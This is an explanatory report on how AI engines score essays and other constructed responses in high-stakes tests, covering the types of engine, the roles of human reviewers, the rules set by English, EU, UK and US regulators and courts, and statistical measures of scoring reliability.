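# AI Scoring in High-Stakes Skills Assessment: Transparency and Human Review

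## How AI scoring works and where people take part

A high-stakes assessment is a test whose result decides something important for the person who takes it. Examples include school exams such as England's GCSEs and A levels, the English tests that universities and immigration authorities ask for, the licensing exams that nurses and teachers must pass, and the tests that employers use to choose among applicants. Software has long marked multiple-choice questions against an answer key. Many tests also ask for a constructed response, an answer that the candidate produces, such as an essay, a recorded speech, a piece of code or the working of a physics problem. A scoring engine is software that scores constructed responses.

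Constructed responses are expensive to score because somebody has to read or listen to each one. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) called the cost and effort of scoring the greatest obstacle to using them in large tests. Trained markers also disagree with one another. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports that the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school, traditionally had two people rate every essay to limit individual errors. This doubles the reading. English exam boards have little time between the exam and the results, and marking every script twice is not considered feasible, according to Williamson in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published by the exams regulator Ofqual in January 2026. One person's mark usually stands unless the script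 is reviewed in a quality check or a later enquiry.

The idea of scoring essays by computer is about sixty years old. Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut began Project Essay Grade in December 1964. As Page reported in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), clerks typed 272 school essays onto punched cards and a program measured 30 surface properties, such as word length and the number of commas. Page called these measurable stand-ins "proxes" and the qualities that teachers care about, such as apt choice of words, "trins". A weighted combination of the proxes correlated at .71 with the judgement of four teachers. The program returned in the 1990s, when Education Week (1995) described a trial on 1,314 essays from an exam that 33 US states used to license teachers. The Intelligent Essay Assessor followed in 1997, and in February 1999 the Educational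 Testing Service (ETS), a large US test maker, put its e-rater engine into commercial use, according to *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025). By 2016 researchers were replacing hand-picked measurements with neural networks. The latest step, as *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) describes it, is to give a general language model the task and the marking criteria without training it on scored responses. The older kinds of engine remain in use.

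### One essay through three scoring engines

Attali and Burstein's 2006 paper includes a student's essay that can serve as a test case. The essay opens with a mother's scolding, argues that people should choose their own long-term goals, and describes a doctor who gave up medicine to become a teacher.

E-rater's second version scores essays on features that people designed. It first counts errors of grammar, usage, mechanics and style, and divides each count by the length of the essay. It then labels passages by their role in the argument. The printed career essay has one thesis, two main points, one supporting passage and a conclusion, along with some introductory material and a sentence labelled irrelevant. *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* (Attali and Burstein, 2004) sets the expected number of elements at eight: a thesis, a conclusion, and three main points with support for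 each. The career essay has five of these, and its shortfall of three matches the average in the almost 18,000 essays Attali and Burstein analysed. Other features measure word length and rarity, and how closely the vocabulary resembles that of essays people had placed at each score from 1 to 6.

The engine puts every feature on a common scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

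Each z is a feature's standardised value, and each w is its weight. Linear regression can find the weights that best reproduce human scores, or experts can set some of them by hand. In the 2004 models, before the designers added essay length, the shortfall feature carried about 26% of the total weight on average and grammar about 6%. A final step rescales the sum and rounds it to a score from 1 to 6.

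An expert with access to the features and weights can therefore trace the career essay's score to its parts, including parts that look bad. Essay length correlated more strongly with the average human score than any other feature did (.71 to .83), so the designers made length an explicit feature whose weight they could limit. Tracing the score also shows that the engine counts the story of the doctor as one supporting passage, whether or not it is persuasive. The same text always gets the same score. The engine learned from essays marked by people. The first version used at least 500 per topic, while the second could use one set of weights for all the topics in a test.

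**A neural network trained on marked answers.** In *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring*, Taghipour and Ng scored essays without hand-designed features. Their kind of network turns each word of the career essay into a list of numbers, passes the lists through layers of calculation in order, and produces a score. During training, the software compares its score for each essay with the human mark and adjusts its internal weights to shrink the gap. Their data set contained 12,978 essays on eight topics. *Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models* (2021) reports that their engine's agreement with the human marks was .76 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect.

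Anyone with the files can print the network's weights, but no weight stands for "supporting passage" or "spelling". Only testing can show whether a score depends on the argument or on something irrelevant. Once training ends, the network gives the same essay the same score each time. *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models* (2021) explains that the network learns from human marks, normally two per essay merged into one. If the markers share a habit, such as generosity towards long essays, the network learns it too, even though nobody chose it.

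To score the career essay with a general language model, the testing organisation sends the model the essay, the rubric (the written criteria for each score) and an instruction to return a score, perhaps with reasons. The model generates text piece by piece, and the score is part of that text. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) stresses how much this differs from older scoring engines. Those engines predict the mark a human would give, so there is evidence linking their scores to human marking. A prompted model has no such link unless someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on marked responses). Changing the wording of the prompt, or the order of the tasks within it, can change the output.

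The organisation can inspect the prompt and the answer, but usually not the text the model learned from, and a provider may update the model without announcing it. The model may also score the same answer differently from one run to the next. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models score 996 short science answers three times each, on five qualities worth 0 to 4 points each. The runs ranked the answers in almost the same way, but two runs gave exactly the same average score only 36% of the time for GPT, 41% for Qianwen and 72% for DeepSeek. GPT's scores typically differed by a little over one point on the 20-point total, which doesn't matter for most candidates but can decide the result for those at the pass mark. Simpler verdicts are easier to repeat. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for second-language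 teaching, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict on all 76 yes-or-no criteria in three runs when it had a reference, while DeepSeek V3.2 changed 5.3% of its verdicts under the same prompt.

Williamson compares the types of engine in a table, condensed here. The table also includes the fine-tuned language model, which falls between the trained network and the prompted model.

| Property | Designed features | Neural network trained on marked responses | Fine-tuned language model | Prompted language model |
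|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can fully interpret how the mark arises | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mark rests on features relevant to the skill | Designers control this | Unknown until investigated | Unknown until investigated | Unknown until investigated |
| Same response always gets the same output | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Marks are reliable | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing |
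| Builders can fully specify the training data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Builders control the training data | Fully | Fully | Only the fine-tuning data | No |
| Engine may learn bias from human marking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engine may carry bias from other training data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The "No" entry for bias from human marking holds only while the prompt contains no marked examples. If an organisation adds a few, the scores will also reflect the habits of whoever marked them. The "Yes" entry for repeatable output is a limited advantage. If a trained network misjudges the career essay, it will give the same wrong score on every run, so a rerun cannot serve as a check. With a prompted model, a different score on the second run at least signals doubt.

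Casabianca and colleagues place the methods on a scale from full transparency to none, with human marking at the transparent end and prompted models at the other. This seems too generous to human marking, since Williamson points out that people, including markers, cannot give complete and faithful accounts of how they reach decisions. However, a human marker does understand the sentences in the essay, and an exam board can ask that marker to defend the score against the mark scheme.

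### Reliability, validity and the words around transparency

*Reliability* is how consistently the same work gets the same score on another occasion or from another marker. Test makers often extend the idea to a second piece of work by the same person. In Attali and Burstein's 2004 data, nearly 2,000 pupils each wrote two essays. E-rater's scores for the two essays correlated at .60, compared with .50 for a single human marker and .58 for the average of two human markers. The correlations are below 1 partly because pupils do not write equally well every time.

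*Validity* is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct, the skill or knowledge that the test is meant to measure. An engine that only counted words would give the career essay the same score every time. As Attali and Burstein observed in 2006, it would also agree with human markers almost as well as they agree with each other, but nobody would accept it as a measure of writing. This is why specialists don't treat agreement with human marks as sufficient proof of validity. The same caution applies to current models. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found that when they showed the models sample essays with marks attached, the average mark moved close to the human average, but the models still ranked the essays in an order almost unrelated to the human one. On structured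 physics questions, the rankings agreed well. The essay result comes from only 55 scripts, and unreliable human marks would also lower the agreement.

*Transparency* concerns what an organisation discloses about its scoring system, to whom and in what detail. This can vary independently of how the engine works. IntelliMetric, a commercial engine of the early 2000s, used hundreds of features that its maker did not disclose, so candidates knew little about it even if its engineers understood it well. A test provider with an opaque neural network could still tell candidates which answers the network scores and when a person steps in.

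An *explanation* accounts for one particular score. For e-rater, "Your essay lacks a third main point and two supporting passages" would be a faithful explanation, meaning that it describes something that did lower the score. A language model can write a more fluent paragraph about the same essay, but Williamson cites research showing that the reasoning steps such models report do not necessarily reflect how they reached the answer. The paragraph may therefore be plausible without describing what affected the score.

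*Reviewability* is how far a competent person, given the records and reasonable time, can tell whether a score is right and correct it if it is wrong. It depends on the task as much as on the engine. If the answer to a science question is the single word "oxygen", a teacher with the mark scheme can check the score in seconds, even if the model that produced it is opaque. A 40-mark essay is harder to review, even with full access to the engine's weights, because the marker must weigh several qualities and choose the level that fits best, and two careful people may defend different marks.

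### Where people take part

A person can remain the *primary marker* while the engine checks their scores. Suppose the person gives the career essay a 4 and the engine gives it a 2. This gap exceeds the organisation's limit, so a second person marks the essay. The engine's score never counts towards the result. Such gaps can also show that a marker needs more training.

In *blind second marking*, a person and the engine each score the essay without seeing the other's score, and the organisation averages or adds the two scores. By 2006 the GMAT, a test for admission to business schools, was combining e-rater's score with a human rater's for every essay. If the human marks blind, the engine's score cannot influence theirs, but this method requires a person to read every response in full.

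A *reviewer* starts from the engine's score and decides whether to keep it. Assurances that a person can check the result usually refer to this role, which Williamson treats with the most suspicion. Seeing the score first can pull the reviewer's judgement towards it, and people often check work less well than they would do it themselves, especially when most of what they check is correct. Reviewing every response also saves no labour. Williamson also reports an argument from legal scholarship that if the person approves the output without examining it, the software has made the decision, even if the procedure attributes it to the person.

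Other organisations have people mark only *routed cases*, the responses that a rule selects. IELTS, whose English test is used for university admission and migration, recommends passing responses to human examiners when the engine's confidence falls below a threshold, with separate systems to flag unusual answers. Texas uses a similar hybrid for its state school tests. A person then marks the response properly, but no one reviews a wrong score that the engine gives with high confidence. Candidates may also face slightly different standards depending on whether the engine or a person marks their answers, which Williamson considers a risk to fairness.

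The *judge of an appeal* gets involved after the result, normally because a candidate has complained. The cases are therefore a biased sample, because someone whose essay received two marks too many has no reason to appeal.

A *statistical monitor* may never read the career essay. This person watches average scores, agreement with human marks and differences between groups of candidates. They can discover that an engine marks one group half a point too low, which no reviewer of single essays would see, but they cannot see errors in single essays. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) shows how much a monitor can miss by looking only at totals, using a case from outside education in which a language model judges the answers of other models. Running the unchanged judge again moved the total score by about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts.

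Exam organisations can combine these roles, or divide the work so that the engine marks some criteria and a person marks others. Williamson asks how far expert monitoring of statistics from machine-marked questions counts as human review, but does not settle the question. The answer is important for English exam boards because Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only marker.

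## Finding out what the law and exam regulators require

A reviewer might see each response next to the engine's score, approve 60 scores an hour and change almost none. A person has then nominally checked every result, but whether this satisfies the rules depends on the country, the kind of test and often the length of the responses. An exam regulator's conditions, data protection law and newer laws on AI can all apply to the same test, and they require different things of the reviewer.

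### England's rule against AI as the sole marker

Ofqual regulates about 240 awarding organisations, the bodies that issue qualifications in England, including the exam boards. In September 2023 it wrote to all of them to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations. Ofqual (2024), a policy paper, explained this position publicly. The rule covers regulated qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels, but not employers' hiring tests.

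Ofqual based its prohibition on its existing rules, which define an assessor as a person who marks work or reviews marking, using criteria to judge the level a learner has reached. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from one awarding organisation to its schools and colleges, quotes this definition and concludes that software cannot be an assessor. The definition is less clear about the reviewer in the example, who counts as an assessor only if they judge the level of the work. A person who clicks "approve" may not be doing so.

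Besides the wording, Ofqual cited the risk that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how marks arise could make results unfair. It chose to act before anyone had shown that these problems were occurring. In Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), Jo Handford and Joanna Williamson add that students spend years preparing on the understanding that trained people who know the subject will mark their exams. Students can also challenge a mark, which is harder to do if the explanation for it is unreliable or missing. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI was not ready for sole marking because it still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. He also wanted students to be able to ask why they received a particular mark, as Heart's *'Cause for anxiety'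 over AI being used by students to cheat* reported from the same hearing.

These reasons call for different remedies. A more accurate engine would address the worry about mistakes, and a more interpretable one would address the worry about challenges. Neither would meet the requirement for human judgement, so even a perfectly accurate engine couldn't mark alone unless Ofqual changed its rules or how it interprets them.

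The rule also depends on what counts as AI. Ofqual follows a government definition under which AI is adaptive (it can go beyond the purpose it was designed for) and autonomous (it can make decisions without a person). Ofqual does not count computer marking as AI if human experts set the marking rules and the system cannot go beyond them. The rule therefore does not cover a program that accepts "oxygen" or "O₂" for one mark, but it clearly covers a prompted language model. An engine like e-rater is harder to classify, because people choose its features but regression may set the weights.

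Awarding organisations may use AI to support human marking. Bauckham gave the example of software that detects unexpected patterns in examiners' marks. The difficult cases fall between this use and marking by AI alone, when AI does most of the marking but a person takes some part. Williamson leaves open what type and degree of human involvement would be enough in these cases.

Ofqual's wording has varied. The 2024 policy paper rules out AI as a "sole marker", while Williamson's working paper refers in one passage to a "sole or primary marker". An exam board could defend the 60-an-hour arrangement under the first wording because a person approves every mark, but it would struggle under the second because the engine supplies nearly all the final marks. A working paper is not a regulation, however, and neither document states how much a person must do before the engine stops being the primary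 marker. A board considering such an arrangement can consult the innovation service Ofqual set up in late 2023, which advises awarding organisations on how a new idea fits the rules before they adopt it.

### Teachers who mark coursework with AI

The rules are more specific for coursework, which teachers mark in their own schools. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the large exam boards, issues common instructions to schools. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (April 2025) let each school decide, after considering data privacy, whether its teachers could use AI to help them mark, but AI could not be the sole marker.

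The wording is stricter in JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)*, which took effect on 1 September 2026. Teachers must not use AI as the "sole or primary means" of marking. They must review all of the work and use their own professional judgement to decide the mark, whatever the tool produced, and they remain responsible for that mark. JCQ's *Instructions for conducting coursework* (2026) applies the same rule to project qualifications and several others.

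The reviewer who approves 60 pieces of work an hour fails this test if the work is long, because no one could review each piece in its entirety at that speed. Coursework essays in A-level history and English can reach 4,000 words, according to *Ofqual boss hears pupils’ confessions on AI* (Booth, 2026). At a brisk 240 words a minute, a teacher would take about 17 minutes to read one, so they could read only three or four an hour, before deciding on any marks. JCQ warns that breaking its marking rules may count as malpractice.

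A minute might be enough for a teacher to read all of a short piece of work. It would then be much harder for an outsider to establish whether the teacher decided the mark or only accepted it. JCQ requires teachers to annotate the work to show how they awarded the marks, but a language model can also write plausible annotations. Students who use AI must name the tool, give the date, keep their prompts and the output, and explain how they used it, but JCQ's paragraphs on marking do not require teachers to do the same.

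External moderation provides a separate check. The exam board selects a sample of work from across the school's range of marks, and a moderator assesses it against the published criteria. If the school's marks differ by more than the permitted tolerance, the board can adjust them or ask the school to reconsider them. This checks the marks regardless of how the teacher produced them, but the moderator does not mark blind, and a sample can miss individual errors.

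A public dispute over the rule began in November 2026, after the Mail on Sunday reported that teachers could mark coursework with chatbots such as ChatGPT. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school, called the guidance preposterous. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* summarises his objections: no evidence shows that general chatbots can mark fairly or accurately, teachers have had no training in marking with them, and nothing restricts which tools teachers use. Van Reyk also pointed to a contradiction within government, since the education secretary, Lucy Powell, had told Parliament that she did not believe AI had a place in marking, while the guidance allowed it.

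JCQ replied that its advice matched the position of the regulator, Ofqual, and that AI could not be the sole or primary means of marking. Ofqual insisted on expert human involvement, oversight and accountability, according to Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), a Hindi-language report on the dispute. The Department for Education said AI could reduce teachers' workload but should not replace their professional judgement.

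JCQ gave this permission in April 2025, before the press reports that presented it as new. Van Reyk's point about evidence is stronger. JCQ does not require a school to show that a tool marks accurately before teachers use it, on the grounds that the teacher decides the mark anyway. A poor tool does limited harm if teachers read everything and judge it independently, but then it also saves them little marking time. If teachers save a lot of time by relying on the tool's marks, its accuracy becomes important and they are probably breaking the rule.

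The coursework most affected may also change soon because students' own use of AI has made it difficult to tell whose work it is. In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), sent on 18 November, Bauckham announced forthcoming proposals to change coursework in A-level history and the three A-level English subjects.

### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

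Data protection law applies to exams, language tests and hiring tests because a candidate's answers and the marker's comments are personal data. The EU's Court of Justice established this in 2017 in the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Losing a university place because of a failed language test would very probably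 count as a significant effect.

Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely". In guidelines adopted in 2018, the European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatic results without any real influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. The person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. An appeal court in Amsterdam reasoned similarly in 2023, when it found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

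The arrangement in which each reviewer checks 60 essays an hour is therefore at serious risk of counting as solely automated, because a reviewer cannot consider all the relevant data for a long essay in one minute. The low rate of score changes is weaker evidence, because a careful reviewer would also change very few scores if the engine was nearly always right.

When an organisation buys its scores from a supplier, the supplier may itself be making an automated decision under Article 22. The Court of Justice ruled on this question for credit scores in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent the figure to banks. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. In this case, a poor score almost always led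 to a refusal. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would not be answerable under Article 22 and the bank could not explain the score.

The Court has not applied this reasoning to exams, but the parallel with a company that supplies essay scores is close, particularly if the test provider's reviewers almost never change those scores. Both the company and the test provider would be unwise to assume that a reviewer's approval takes the engine's score outside Article 22.

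Article 15 gives people access to their data and, for automated decisions covered by Article 22, to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court explained what that means in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. Explaining how a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough.

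For a candidate, this suggests an explanation such as "a second supported argument would have raised your score from 4 to 5", if that is true of the engine. Disclosing a neural network's weights would not satisfy the test. Trade secrets do not automatically exempt a supplier. If the supplier claims that an explanation would reveal them, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the supplier's interests against the candidate's.

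The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically.

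The new law is more permissive and generally lets an organisation make significant decisions by automated means, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health information. The organisation must still tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Data protection law would therefore let a British test provider use an engine alone to score essays if it offered these safeguards, but an English exam board could not do this because Ofqual's rule also applies.

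The Act does not define "meaningful" by review time, reviewer training or how often reviewers change scores. Ministers can specify in regulations which cases do or do not qualify. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has long advised that a token gesture is not enough. The 60-an-hour arrangement would probably fail for long essays but might pass for one-line answers, which a reviewer can check in a minute.

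### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the scoring system as a product, whether or not it has been used to make a decision about a particular person. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include determining admission and evaluating learning outcomes in education, and evaluating job candidates in employment. An engine that scores university entrance essays or recorded interview answers is therefore normally high-risk. The list does not name exams for professional licences, so their status depends on how closely the exam is tied to education, vocational training or recruitment. The Act can also apply to a test provider outside the EU if people use the engine's output within it.

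Article 6 exempts some systems on the list that pose no significant risk, such as those that look for deviations from earlier patterns of human decisions and do not replace the human assessment. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. Such checks resemble the quality assurance that Ofqual encourages. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and an engine that proposes the score would be hard to fit within it.

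The main duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the engine, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. An exam board that builds its own engine is both. The articles that matter most for transparency and review are these:

| Article | Who must act | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and known risks, how to interpret its output, and the human oversight measures |
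| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is being used on them |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision to a person whom it significantly and adversely affects |

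Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output that one would have rejected if judging independently. The Act is unusual in naming the problem, but Article 14 only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. A provider could add a warning to the screen and a deployer could add an hour of training, and the reviewer might still approve 60 scores an hour. If that reviewer is qualified, trained and free to overrule the engine, the arrangement does not obviously breach the Act. A regulator would have to argue that the workload leaves the reviewer no real ability to oversee the system. That argument seems sound for long essays, but the Act sets no maximum rate of review.

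When an AI system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, the same article generally requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act contains no such rule for exams or hiring.

Article 86 is more useful to the candidate in one respect, because it covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output even if they are not solely automated. An organisation therefore cannot avoid explaining the engine's role by saying that a person reviewed the result. The right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

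As adopted, the Act applied the duties for educational and hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The postponement takes effect only once the European Parliament and the Council have adopted it and the EU has published it in its Official Journal. An organisation should take its date from the current text of Article 113, which sets out when each part of the Act applies. The proposal concerned the chapter that contains Articles 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the organisation should check that article's date separately.

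### The United States

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR or the AI Act. Its best-known court case about secret scores concerned teachers in Houston, Texas. The city's school district used a statistical model from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and used the resulting ratings in dismissal decisions. SAS treated the model as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score.

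The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go to trial. The US Constitution forbids public bodies from taking a person's property, which can include a protected job, without due process. The judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, and so could lose their jobs by mistake. The district would not promptly correct even a known error, because rerunning the analysis for one teacher could change other teachers' scores. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its model. If the secrecy was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to stop the district from using the scores in this way. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

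The ruling is a limited guide to exams. One trial court issued it before any trial, it concerned a public employer, and the teachers already held the jobs at stake. A private language test would not face the same constitutional claim, and someone applying for a first licence might not have a property interest to protect. Essay scores also differ from the Houston ratings in a way that helps the organisation, because an independent marker can rescore an essay without knowing anything about the engine. For the 60-an-hour arrangement, a due process claim would therefore depend less on the first review than on whether a candidate could later get a proper review.

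Federal discrimination law and varying state and city rules apply to hiring tests. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer whose test disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex may have to show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The law can therefore force an employer to produce evidence of validity, but only after someone has shown the unequal effect.

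New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion. The employer must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each sex, racial and ethnic group that scores above the median, then compares those shares. A tool could pass even if its scores had little to do with the job, as long as the groups did about equally well. Adding a reviewer who approves almost every score would probably not exempt the tool, because the city's rules cover tools whose score counts for more than any other criterion.

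Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when AI will analyse their video interviews, explain in general terms how the AI works and get their consent. Since January 2026, it has also banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and required them to give notice when they use any AI in hiring. These duties apply whether or not a reviewer approves the scores.

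California has come closest to defining human review. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions, which larger businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover employment and educational opportunities. A business falls outside these rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The reviewer who handles 60 essays an hour may meet the first and last conditions but would struggle to show that they had analysed a long essay in one minute. If the review didn't meet all three conditions, the business would have to notify candidates, give them access to information about the decision and, unless an exception applied, let them opt out.

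Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but later postponed it, so employers there need to check the current text and start date.

### Errors that a compliant review can leave behind

Suppose two organisations each have a reviewer check 1,000 essay scores at 60 an hour, and each reviewer changes ten scores, all correctly. If the engine had given 12 wrong scores at the first organisation and 100 at the second, two wrong scores remain at the first and 90 at the second. Both logs show nearly 17 hours of review and a change rate of 1%.

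None of the rules above requires an organisation to measure how many wrong scores its reviewers find. JCQ's instructions and the California rules describe what the reviewer must do. The GDPR guidelines add that the reviewer must have real influence, and the AI Act adds competence and training. Reviewers have missed errors in experiments, which is a reason to doubt that meeting these requirements is enough to ensure that wrong scores are caught.

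Some rules require other measurements. The AI Act requires the provider to declare the engine's accuracy, which covers only its scores before human review. New York's audit compares results between groups. JCQ's moderation comes closest because it checks marks after the teacher has settled them. It would reveal that a school's marks were badly out of line, but not whether the cause was the tool, the teacher's own judgement or the teacher's willingness to accept the tool's proposed marks.

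The rate at which reviewers change scores is a poor measure of how well they catch errors, and making it a target would be dangerous. If a regulator treated a low rate as proof of token review, an organisation could satisfy it by telling reviewers to change more scores, including correct ones. To judge a reviewer, the organisation needs reference marks for a sample of the responses, so that it knows which scores were wrong before the review. It also has to decide what share of those errors the reviewer must catch, because none of these laws or instructions specifies one.

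## Measuring the model's reliability against that of human markers

A reference mark is one that an organisation treats as correct, usually because several trained markers have agreed on it. Comparing an engine's scores with reference marks shows how often the engine is wrong. However, the usual measures can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same engine, and the human marks also contain errors.

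### Four ways to compare two sets of marks

Suppose a human marker and an engine each place the same 100 essays in one of three bands:

| | Engine: low | Engine: middle | Engine: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: low | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Human: middle | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Human: high | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

*Exact agreement* is the share of responses that get the same mark from both:

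exact agreement = responses with identical marks ÷ all responses

The agreement rate here is (20 + 40 + 20) ÷ 100, or 80%. This figure is easy to understand, but it doesn't distinguish near misses from gross errors, and it includes agreement that occurs by chance. An engine that put every essay in the middle band would agree with the human marker on half of them and never be more than one band out.

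*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) corrects for chance and penalises large differences more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ ÷ Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the human put in band i and the engine put in band j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected there by chance if both kept their totals for each band but assigned the essays independently. It equals the row total times the column total, divided by 100. Because the formula squares the gap between the two bands, an error of two bands counts four times as much as an error of one.

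In the example, 20 essays are one band apart and none are two apart, so the top sum is 20. By chance, each of the four cells next to the diagonal would hold 25 × 50 ÷ 100 = 12.5 essays, which puts 50 essays one band apart. Each of the two far corners would hold 25 × 25 ÷ 100 = 6.25, which puts 12.5 essays two bands apart. The bottom sum is therefore 50 × 1 + 12.5 × 4 = 100, and QWK is 1 − 20 ÷ 100 = 0.80.

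The QWK matches the exact agreement by coincidence. If all 20 disagreements were between the low and high bands, exact agreement would still be 80%, but QWK would drop to 0.20. The engine that always assigns the middle band gets a QWK of 0.

The *standardised mean difference* shows whether the engine is generous or harsh overall:

standardised mean difference = (mean engine score − mean human mark) ÷ standard deviation of the human marks

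The two means in the example are equal, so the standardized difference is 0. If the engine's marks were one mark higher than human marks on average, and human marks had a standard deviation of 10, the standardized difference would be 0.10.

All three measures treat the human mark as correct. The *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE) instead compares the engine with the true score, the average mark that a response would get from a very large number of trained markers:

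PRMSE = 1 − mean squared difference between engine and true scores ÷ variance of the true scores

A PRMSE of 1 means the engine predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the average. Nobody can observe a true score, but if some responses have two human marks, the disagreement between them shows how much error a single mark contains. Suppose human marks have a variance of 100 and two markers' scores correlate at 0.75, so that true scores have a variance of 75 and marking error accounts for the other 25. If the mean squared difference between the engine and a single human mark is 40, 25 of that is the human's error and 15 is the engine's. PRMSE is therefore 1 − 15 ÷ 75 = 0.80.

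### A perfect correlation that changes grades

Many studies report only the correlation between engine scores and human marks. Correlation does not measure whether the engine is more generous than human markers or spreads its scores differently, so it can be perfect even when many of the grades are wrong.

An engine could rank every candidate exactly as human markers do but shrink their marks 20% towards a mean of 60. Its score would be 60 + 0.8 × (human mark − 60). A candidate with a human mark of 71 would get 68.8 and miss the top grade if its boundary were 70. Reaching 70 would take a human mark of 72.5. If human marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the candidates who received the top grade from human markers would lose it. A candidate with a human mark of 36 would get 40.8 and pass an exam with a pass mark of 40.

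The more sophisticated measures barely register the problem. The mean difference is 0 and QWK is about 0.98. An expanded formula for PRMSE, given by Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, splits it into three parts:

PRMSE = r² − (difference in means)² ÷ Var(T) − (r × SD(T) − SD(M))² ÷ Var(T)

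Here T is the true score, M is the engine's score and r is the correlation between them. If the human marks in the example are the true scores, PRMSE is 1 − 0 − (1 − 0.8)² = 0.96. Exact agreement is the only measure that would look bad, and on a 100-point scale it is low for almost any marker. The organisation would have to count how many candidates change grade.

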